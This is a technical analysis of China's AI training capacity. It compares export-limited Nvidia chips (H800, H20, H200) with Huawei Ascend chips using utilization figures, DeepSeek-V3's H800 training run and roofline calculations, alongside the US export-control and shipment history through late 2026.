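# How Much Frontier Training China's Mix of Export-Limited and Domestic AI Chips Can Do

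## What training capacity means, and which chips China has

Training capacity is the amount of arithmetic a developer can put into making an AI model in a given time. It depends on how many accelerators (processors built for AI arithmetic) the developer has, how fast each one is, how well the software keeps them busy and how often the whole installation breaks down. Some of the accelerators Chinese developers use are the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia weakened so that it could keep selling in China under US export rules. Others come from Chinese designers, mainly Huawei, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Most of the rest are smuggled top-end Nvidia chips or chips rented in foreign data centres.

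Estimates of this stock usually add up the chips' rated speeds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, estimates the total as equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. It is harder to estimate how much frontier training (training models that compete with the world's best) the stock can support, because every chip delivers less than its rated speed in a training run, and the shortfall varies considerably from chip to chip.

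### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in steps. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The backward pass then works through the model in reverse to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error. Chips that handled different parts of the batch exchange and average their gradients, and every copy of the model applies the same update.

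Training a large model takes many chips for memory alone. In a common setup each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training, because the chips store the parameter in a short and a long form, its gradient, and two running averages that the update rule needs. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore needs 8 terabytes before it processes any text, which is the entire memory of 100 chips with 80 GB each. Finishing the training in a reasonable time takes many more chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, writes in its analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the arithmetic units spend more time idle, waiting for data. A training step can't finish until the chips have exchanged gradients, so one slow chip or congested link delays all the others.

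Inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, is easier than training to spread across separate groups of chips. Each copy of the model runs on one server or a few and can answer a question without contacting other copies, so an operator can add chips in small lots, in different cities and from different makers. The chips running a single copy must still work together. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory) often matters more for inference than arithmetic speed does, while training needs plenty of both. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also involves inference, because the model has to generate a lot of text before it can learn from the results.

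Engineers have four main ways to split a training step among chips, and large runs usually combine several of them. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch, and the groups exchange gradients once per step. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications within each layer. The chips have to combine partial results several times per layer, so engineers use it only among chips with very fast links. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on successive chips. Little data passes between the chips, but some of them sit idle at the start and end of each step. Expert parallelism spreads the parts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips. Such a model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

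### From rated speed to delivered throughput

A simple approximation gives the arithmetic that a run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because the chips have to compute gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate values that pass between layers. The formula uses active parameters because each token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through only some of the parameters, although all of them take up memory. It leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. This part grows with the length of the text, so the formula gives too low a figure for very long inputs.

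Take a model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. It needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Estimates of the computing power available for training start with each chip's peak throughput, the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) at which its maker rates it. The rating depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8, and chips with FP8 hardware typically run FP8 operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. For the H100, Epoch AI uses 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) at 16 bits and 1,979 TFLOP/s at FP8. Both are "dense" figures. Makers sometimes advertise double the dense rate by assuming that half of the numbers are zero in a certain pattern, but large training runs rarely use this technique.

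Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic while training is running. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate values from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. MFU doesn't count this repeated work, even though it keeps the chip busy. An MFU figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which peak it is measured against. An H100 that delivers 400 TFLOP/s of useful work has an MFU of 40% against its BF16 peak and 20% against its FP8 peak.

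Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which a training run makes lasting progress, excluding time lost to failures, restarts and repeated work. If a cluster crashes once a day and loses half an hour restarting and another half hour redoing unsaved work, its goodput is 23 hours out of 24, or about 96%.

Put together:

delivered throughput = number of chips × peak × MFU × goodput

A chip with a high MFU can still train models slowly, because MFU is a fraction of the chip's own peak. Suppose one developer has 10,000 H800s, each with a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and reaches an MFU of 35%. Another has 10,000 H20s, each with a peak of 148 TFLOP/s, and reaches 60%. Goodput is 90% for both. (The percentages are invented for the example.) Each H800 delivers about 312 TFLOP/s and each H20 about 80, so the 40-billion-parameter run above would take the first developer about 13 days and the second about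 52.

Tuning could not close that gap. Even at an MFU of 100%, an H20 would deliver only 148 TFLOP/s, which an H800 passes at an MFU of 15%. Buying more H20s could match the H800 cluster with about 39,000 chips in total, though it is a big assumption that MFU and goodput would hold up in a cluster four times the size.

### How the export rules shaped the chips

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The controls covered chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. According to ChinaTalk, the criteria were arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, which let Nvidia sell modified versions of the A100 and H100 in China. These chips, the A800 and H800, had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the originals but slower links between chips.

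In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred these chips too and set much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, an upgraded H100, but high memory bandwidth. Nvidia weakened each chip in whatever way the rule in force at the time required.

Peaks below are dense, in TFLOP/s. Link speeds count one direction only, so that the 900 GB/s Nvidia advertises for the H100 becomes 450.

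| Chip | BF16 peak | FP8 peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip link | Date and status in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (reference) | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s | Late 2022; US bars export |
| A800 | 312 | none | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 200 GB/s | October 2022; US bars export since October 2023 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 200 GB/s | Late 2022; US bars export since October 2023 |
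| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 450 GB/s | February 2024; halted April 2025, later allowed again for vetted buyers; Nvidia not shipping as of November 2026 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 2024; US licences case by case since January 2026; Beijing restricts imports; Nvidia not shipping as of November 2026 |
| Ascend 910B | about 330 | none | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | about 200 GB/s | In production since early 2024; domestic |
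| Ascend 910C | about 760 | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Huawei's top chip of 2025; domestic |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 GB/s | Mass production since early 2026; domestic |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1,000 GB/s | Due in the last quarter of 2026; domestic |

These figures are ratings, not measurements, and the Ascend figures are less certain than the Nvidia ones. The peaks for the 910B and 910C are derived from the conversion factors in ChinaTalk's count. McGuire's figure for the 910C, 80% of the H100's processing power, would put its peak slightly higher. The BF16 peaks for the 950 chips assume half the FP8 rate. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to carry 96 GB of memory, because high-bandwidth memory is the part Huawei finds hardest to get. The 950PR has no high-bandwidth memory and probably uses something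 closer to the cheaper memory in phones and laptops. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt.

Whether Huawei's 950 is faster than its 910C depends on the number format used in training. McGuire describes the 950 as a step backwards from the 910C, while Epoch AI calls it Huawei's most powerful chip. McGuire uses total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format. By that measure the 910C scores about 12,000 (760 × 16) and the 950 scores 8,000 (1,000 × 8). But the 910C has no native FP8 support, so a developer training in FP8 would get a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s from the 950 and no more than 760 TFLOP/s, the 16-bit peak, from the 910C.

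Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms. Their chips are much weaker than Huawei's. ChinaTalk's unit counts and totals for the four named firms after Huawei imply that each chip has 13% to 26% of an H100's rated speed. Smuggling adds more powerful chips, mostly H100s, H200s and the newer B200s, though ChinaTalk cautions that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them.

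### H20 and H200 sales in late 2026

The US government stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, a third party in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must pass screening. A 25% tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States. Nvidia's two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.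 In November, that article still listed both the H20 and the H200 as chips that vetted Chinese firms may buy.

The US has approved far more chips for China than have been delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional committee figures in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Much of the delay was due to Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It began allowing H200 imports case by case in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under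 case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's US-licensed allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in China in the quarter to October 25. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval.

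The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 chips. In its chip sales dataset, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosures to derive an average Hopper price of about $25,000 outside China. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy a little under 100,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost about $15 billion. Either the Hong Kong estimate is too high or Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales to China in that quarter. The number of chips that had reached mainland data centres by November was probably in the tens of thousands, and perhaps 100,000 at most.

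The American policy stands for now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that he didn't expect it to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for H200 sales and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, was back in the job on November 23, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026). It is unclear whether the halt will outlast his return.

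Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent barred Nvidia chips abroad, for example in Malaysia. A new US rule requires the owners of such chips to get a licence before they lease significant computing power to Chinese companies. Owners with existing Chinese clients have 90 days to get a licence or drop those clients. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* notes that much will depend on enforcement.

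### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

Because the chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's rated speed divided by the H100's. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 rating by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. For chips without FP8, such as the 910C, it divides the 16-bit rating by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. An H800 counts as 1 H100e, a 910C as about 0.77, a 950 as about 0.5 and an H20 as 0.15.

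A total in H100e multiplies two terms of the identity above, the number of chips and their peak performance. It leaves out MFU and goodput, so it is a fair guide to training capacity only if those are similar on every kind of chip.

H100-equivalents may not measure training capacity well. An H800 counts as a full H100, although its links to other chips run at less than half the speed and a large training run depends on those links at every step. The unit also ignores memory. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, yet ChinaTalk, which uses the unit for lack of a better one, considers the H20 arguably stronger for inference. The comparison also depends on number format. A 910C has 0.77 of an H100's peak performance when both work in 16 bits, but 0.38 if the H100 trains in FP8.

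Software is the hardest omission to quantify. The most demanding developers have used Nvidia's software layer, CUDA, for many years, while Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI therefore thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figures suggest. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, well below the 80% that its rating implies. McGuire was arguing against H200 exports, and a low number supported that argument, but the researchers work for a company that would benefit from a good domestic chip.

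## H800: full computing power with a slower link between chips

An H800 counts as one H100 in H100-equivalents, even though its links to other chips are less than half as fast as an H100's. The best evidence on whether that is fair comes from a single training run, that of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s and later published detailed measurements of how the chips performed.

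ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States barred them, along with about 121,000 of the older A800.

### What Nvidia cut

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's account of the hardware behind the model, reports that the H800 keeps the H100's memory and its speed in the arithmetic used for training, but has less bandwidth on NVLink, the fast link between chips in one server (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia cut that bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400, counting both directions. Of the 200 GB/s available each way, DeepSeek got about 160 in practice. Nvidia also lowered the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models.

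The slower link hurts tensor parallelism most, because the chips can do little else until each exchange of partial results finishes. If engineers split every layer of DeepSeek-V3 across eight chips in the usual way, each chip would have to send about 6 MB over NVLink for every token. At 80% of the links' rated speeds, that would take about 38 microseconds on an H800 and 17 on an H100. Each chip's share of the arithmetic would take about 81 microseconds at the speed DeepSeek reached, so by this rough estimate the exchanges would lengthen the work by nearly half on H800s and about a fifth on H100s.

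Pipeline and data parallelism depend much less on NVLink. Expert parallelism produces heavy traffic, but the experts of a large model are spread across many servers, so the network between servers is usually the bottleneck. Each of DeepSeek's servers has eight chips and eight cards for InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. Each card carries 50 GB/s at best and about 40 GB/s in practice. H100 servers commonly have the same cards, so an H800 cluster is at little disadvantage in traffic between servers.

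Nvidia had made the A800 from the A100 in the same way. The A100 had 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, according to the chip table in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and the A800 has 400. This cut did less harm than the H800's because a slower chip needs less data per second. At peak speed, an A800 performs about 1,600 operations in the time its link takes to send one byte, an H100 about 2,200 and an H800 about 4,900. Relative to its computing speed, the A800 therefore has a faster link than the H100. Its limits in training are its lower BF16 peak, less than a third of the H100's, and its lack of FP8 hardware.

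### DeepSeek's remedies and what they cost

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. To fit the 671-billion-parameter model in memory, it split the model by layers and by experts instead. Zhao and colleagues found that splitting by layers left chips idle for 2.06 seconds of a 19.9-second step, or about 10%. Memory was also tight, according to *Memory*, an analysis of the run by the engineer ezyang.

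To reduce traffic between servers, DeepSeek changed the model's design. Each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, 32 on each of eight servers, and a component called the router picks eight of them for each token. Without a limit, those eight could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted them to at most four. A token's data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside, so the limit halves the worst-case traffic. However, the router sometimes has to pass over a higher-scoring expert because it is on a fifth server. DeepSeek checked the effect on accuracy in smaller models, but Zhao and colleagues give no figure for it.

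Even with that limit, the traffic would slow training badly if the chips had to wait for it. The chips send each token's data as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Sending them to one server and back at 40 GB/s takes about half a microsecond. Over four servers, 58 expert layers and both the forward and backward passes, this comes to about 240 microseconds per token, or about 490 with eight servers. A chip in DeepSeek's run spent about 650 microseconds per token in total. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report on the company's training software, warns that unoptimized expert traffic can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

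DeepSeek handled the slower link with a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip computes on one small batch while another batch's data is in transit. The chips spent about 14 of the 19.9 seconds running forward and backward work side by side in this way. DualPipe also shortens, but doesn't eliminate, the idle periods of pipeline parallelism. It uses more memory because each chip has to hold the intermediate values of more than one batch, and engineers have to time computation and communication together.

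Moving the data also uses part of the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors, according to Nexan Insights' *DeepSeek’s Hardware Innovations*, and during training DeepSeek used up to 20 of them (about 15%) for communication instead of the model's arithmetic. Those units forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the results that came back from the experts, and converted number formats. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips have a separate processor for this work.

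DeepSeek also trained largely in FP8, which doubles the chip's peak speed and halves the data sent to the experts for each token, though the results still return in 16 bits. Rounding errors can build up with so few bits, and the H800 makes this worse because its matrix units keep only 13 fractional bits when adding products. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, but the chip had to move partial results out of the matrix units to apply these factors, which lost some of the speed gained from FP8. In tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the relative loss of accuracy against BF16 stayed below 0.25%.

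FP8 doubles peak computing speed over BF16, but it speeds up training by much less. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025), which tested FP8 methods on a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, found that simply swapping in FP8 routines raised throughput by 3% over BF16, while a careful redesign raised it by up to 21%. Much of a training step isn't matrix multiplication, and converting between formats takes time.

DeepSeek's network design lowers the cost of a large cluster with almost no effect on training speed. Each of the eight chips in a server connects to a separate network, or plane, so up to 16,384 chips can be served with two layers of switches instead of three. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, against $7,500 for a three-layer network. Training ran at about 273 billion tokens a day, the same as on a conventional single-plane network. However, data moving between planes has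 to pass through a server, which adds delay. DeepSeek deployed only a little over 2,000 chips, for what Zhao and colleagues call policy and regulatory reasons. The design saved no money at that size, because an ordinary two-layer network for 2,048 chips costs the same per connection.

### How much of the H800's peak the run used

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, the rate Zhao and colleagues measured, this takes 54 days on 2,048 chips, or about 2.67 million H800-hours. The formula from the previous section then gives the useful work per chip:

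6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

3.3 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (2.67 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 342 TFLOP/s

This is about 35% of the H800's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives the project's total as 2.788 million H800-hours. That leaves only about 4% for the later training stages and any time lost to failures. Either the run went remarkably smoothly or DeepSeek left downtime out of its total, so 35% is better read as an MFU than as a measure that includes goodput. The total also excludes the experiments that came before the project.

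Zhao and colleagues give higher figures of 38.9% and 43.7% for the same speed, because they include the computation for attention. Attention compares tokens in pairs, but a language model needs only the pairs that link a token to earlier text, about half of the total. The 38.9% figure counts only that half, while the 43.7% figure counts every pair, as Nvidia's Megatron software has traditionally done. The choice of peak makes a bigger difference, since the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak.

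| Arithmetic counted as useful | Operations per token | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters, no attention | 222 billion | 342 | 35% | 17% |
| With the half of attention the model needs | 250 billion | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| With the full attention grid | 280 billion | 432 | 44% | 22% |

All six percentages describe the same run at the same speed. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, so the FP8 column better shows how much of the chip's computing power went unused. The BF16 column is more useful for comparing this run with others, most of which used BF16.

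No training run gets close to 100%. H100s reach 700 to 750 TFLOP/s on plain BF16 matrix multiplication, according to benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Blablová and Rahman cite. Mixture-of-experts models also spend less of their time on matrix multiplication than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia measured the share at about 70% for Meta's dense Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Part of the remaining time goes to sorting tokens by expert, and the many small experts produce matrices too small to keep a chip fully busy. These losses also occur on an H100.

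### What the slow link cost

The same formula, without attention, gives a rough comparison with other runs. The figures for DeepSeek's two earlier models come from Volcengine's *DeepSeek 开源周(二)*, a post on ByteDance's cloud platform that repeats DeepSeek's numbers. The Llama figures come from Willison.

| Model | Chip | Type | GPU-hours per trillion tokens | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
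|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | H800 | Dense | 300,600 | 371 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | H800 | Mixture of experts, 21 billion active | 172,800 | 203 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | Mixture of experts, 37 billion active | about 180,000 | 342 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | Dense | about 2,060,000 | 328 | 33% |

DeepSeek trained its dense model on H800s at least as efficiently as Meta trained its own on H100s. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because Meta trained a much larger model on a much larger cluster and may have counted lost time that DeepSeek didn't. Even so, the slower link doesn't appear to have reduced efficiency much.

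A better comparison is DeepSeek-V3 itself running on H100s. The model has become a standard test, and ezyang notes in *DeepSeek-V3* that the industry benchmark MLPerf 6.0 includes it as a pre-training task. Nvidia's software reaches 368 TFLOP/s per H100 on the model in FP8, according to a summary by WisPaper (2026). This fits the "high-teens MFU" in NVIDIA's *MoE Hardware Configuration Reference*, if Nvidia measures against the FP8 peak. DeepSeek got 385 TFLOP/s from each H800, or 432 counting the full attention grid, as Nvidia may still do. So DeepSeek's H800s were at least as fast as H100s running Nvidia's software, although the two set-ups differ and Nvidia may have tuned its newer chips more carefully.

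Nvidia's H100 set-up also shows that only some of DeepSeek's remedies were specific to the H800. It splits layers across two chips with tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided. But it also uses an eight-stage pipeline and DeepEP, the communication software that DeepSeek wrote for its H800s and then released publicly. An H100 cluster therefore has some of the same idle time and communication work. The run would have been about 30% faster if a faster link had removed all of DeepSeek's pipeline idling and freed all 20 processing units, but the real penalty was probably well below that.

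The engineering burden was larger. DeepSeek-V2 reached only 20% of peak on the same type of chip, or 25% with attention included, against 39% for V3. Some of the improvement came from FP8 and from V3 doing more arithmetic per token, which makes communication easier to overlap with computation. But much of it must have come from better scheduling and communication software, and developers without such skilled engineers would probably have been closer to V2's figure. DeepSeek has since released DeepEP and its FP8 matrix routines, which make these gains easier for others to achieve.

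For a developer with good software, counting an H800 as an H100 is roughly right, at least in clusters the size of DeepSeek's, which had 2,048 chips. That was less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese customers bought, and DeepSeek's run is not evidence that ten times as many would work equally well together. The H800 is also ageing. NVIDIA reports 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of its newer GB300s, about four times what DeepSeek got from an H800.

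## H20: high memory bandwidth with little computing power

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed, whereas it had cut the H800's links to other chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025, nearly 13 times the number of H800s. Those H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s. That conversion is about right for some kinds of work but greatly undervalues the chip for others.

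### The roofline model

A chip can't compute faster than its arithmetic units allow, and it can't work on data that hasn't arrived from memory. The roofline model combines these two limits:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. As intensity rises, attainable speed rises with it until it reaches the chip's peak, and then stays flat. The turning point is the peak divided by the bandwidth:

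H20: 148 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 37 operations per byte

H100: 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 operations per byte

A chip is memory-bound below its turning point and compute-bound above it. The H800 has the same BF16 peak and memory bandwidth as the H100, so its turning point is also 295.

| Operations per byte | H20, TFLOP/s (share of peak) | H100, TFLOP/s (share of peak) | H100 speed ÷ H20 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
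| 1 | 4 (3%) | 3.35 (0.3%) | 0.84 |
| 37 | 148 (100%) | 124 (13%) | 0.84 |
| 100 | 148 (100%) | 335 (34%) | 2.3 |
| 295 or more | 148 (100%) | 989 (100%) | 6.7 |

Most of the arithmetic in training is at the bottom of this table. Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes 2n³ operations. If the chip moves both inputs and the result once, at two bytes per number, it moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. The H20 can reach its peak computing speed at a width of 111, and the H100 at 886. DeepSeek-V3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide. At that size the H20's extra bandwidth doesn't help, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

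### Generating text

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. In BF16, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so a chip generating a single answer does about one operation per byte it reads. Both chips' arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time, and the H20 is 19% faster because its memory is faster.

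Operators reduce this idle time by generating many answers at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. A batch of 37 answers keeps the H20's arithmetic units fully busy, while an H100 needs 295. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because each expert handles only some of the tokens. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, gives a formula for the batch size these models need, which works out to about 1,050 answers for DeepSeek-V3 on H20s and 8,400 on H800s.

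Batching doesn't help with attention, because each answer has its own key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip has to read again for every new token. The amount of arithmetic per byte of cache depends on the model's design. For a cache stored in 8 bits, StepFun puts it at 32 operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 128 for its own Step-3 and 512 for DeepSeek-V3. In FP8, the turning point is 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 591 for the H800. Qwen3's attention is therefore memory-bound on both chips, but DeepSeek-V3's is far above the H20's turning point, so computing power limits it on that chip.

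StepFun also estimated what generation would cost on each chip, using rated speeds and rental prices. Dividing out the prices gives the output of one H20 as a share of one H800's:

| Model | Attention, operations per byte | Output with 8,000 tokens of context | Output with 32,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 76% | 104% |
| Step-3 | 128 | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | 17% | 17% |

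ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference thus holds only for models like Qwen3 with long contexts. For DeepSeek-V3, the H20 does little better than its H100e rating of 0.15. These figures are theoretical limits that assume the chips are always fully used and ignore the network. StepFun expects a real H800 to fall well short of them on DeepSeek-V3's experts, with that part of the work costing two or three times the theoretical amount. Even this would raise the H20's share only to about 23%. StepFun also designed Step-3 to run cheaply on weaker chips, so the comparison favors its own model.

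### Measured training results

The H20's low peak speed makes it slow, but also easier to use fully, so it can have a high MFU in training. At 100 operations per byte of memory traffic, the H20 runs at its peak while the H100 reaches only 34% of its own, yet the H100 is still more than twice as fast. The H20 also spends less of its time waiting for other chips. It performs at most about 330 operations in the time its NVLink takes to send one byte, compared with 4,900 for the H800.

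*MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes ByteDance's training system, tested this by training Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in separate runs on 32 H20s, 32 A100s and 32 H800s. MFU was lower on the faster chips. The paper's explanation is that routing and sorting tokens depend on memory bandwidth, which differs much less between the chips than arithmetic speed does.

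As a rough calculation, suppose an H800 spends half of each training step on matrix multiplication and half on memory-bound work. On an H20, the multiplication would take 6.7 times as long and the memory-bound work 0.84 times as long, making the whole step about 3.8 times as long. The H20 would spend 89% of the step on multiplication, which is why its MFU would look good.

*RoutePack* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, provides the most direct measurements. It covers the training stage of reinforcement learning on two of Ant's mixture-of-experts models: Ling-3.0-Tiny, with 7.9 billion parameters (1.3 billion active), and Ling-3.0-Flash, with 124 billion (5.1 billion active). The H20-3e is a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory. The study reports tokens per second, and the last two columns below are calculated from those figures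 using 6 operations per active parameter per token. The chip count for Flash follows from its eight-way data parallelism and four pipeline stages.

| Model | Chips | Tokens per second | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-Tiny | 8 H20 | 42,400 | 41 | 28% |
| Ling-3.0-Tiny | 8 H20-3e | 47,100 | 46 | 31% |
| Ling-3.0-Tiny | 8 H200 | 92,400 | 90 | 9% |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 32 H20-3e | 37,000 | 35 | 24% |

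The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's peak computing speed but trained the small model only 2.2 times as fast. Its advantage would probably be larger in pre-training a large model, because the matrices are bigger. The H20's MFU was three times the H200's but still less than one-third. MFU understates the work the chips did, because its formula leaves out the recomputation of intermediate values and attention, which matters at the 16,000-token lengths used for Tiny.

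Ant's earlier model Ling-Plus, with 28.8 billion active parameters, allows a larger-scale but less certain comparison. Ant's Ling team trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five types of chip, which *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) identifies only by letter. Device E, with a peak of 147 TFLOP/s, 96 GB of memory and FP8 support, matches the H20. Device D, with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 80 GB, matches the H100 or H800. The team estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system. At Ant's hourly price of 27.5 yuan, device D would have delivered about 208 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 21%. The team doesn't say which chips the lower-specification system used, but if they were all device E, at 5.64 yuan an hour, each delivered about 53 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 36%, and it took 3.9 of them to match one device D.

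In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a higher MFU for inference, above 75% on the H20, using a model built for inputs of up to a million tokens. This shows that the chip can stay close to its peak on big matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work of reading long inputs. But inference, unlike training, has no backward pass and no gradients to exchange.

### How many H20s replace an H800

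At an assumed MFU of 60%, an H20 delivers 148 × 0.6 ≈ 89 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek's H800s delivered about 342 TFLOP/s, so it would take about 3.8 H20s to replace one H800.

The 60% is a generous assumption. Ant's results are about half that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for more than 40% and warns that a four-stage pipeline can by itself leave chips idle 15% to 25% of the time. At 40%, an H20 would deliver 59 TFLOP/s, and nearly six would be needed per H800. But the 89 TFLOP/s assumes BF16, and DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8. FP8 would help the H20 more than it helped the H800, because an H20 spends more of its time on arithmetic.

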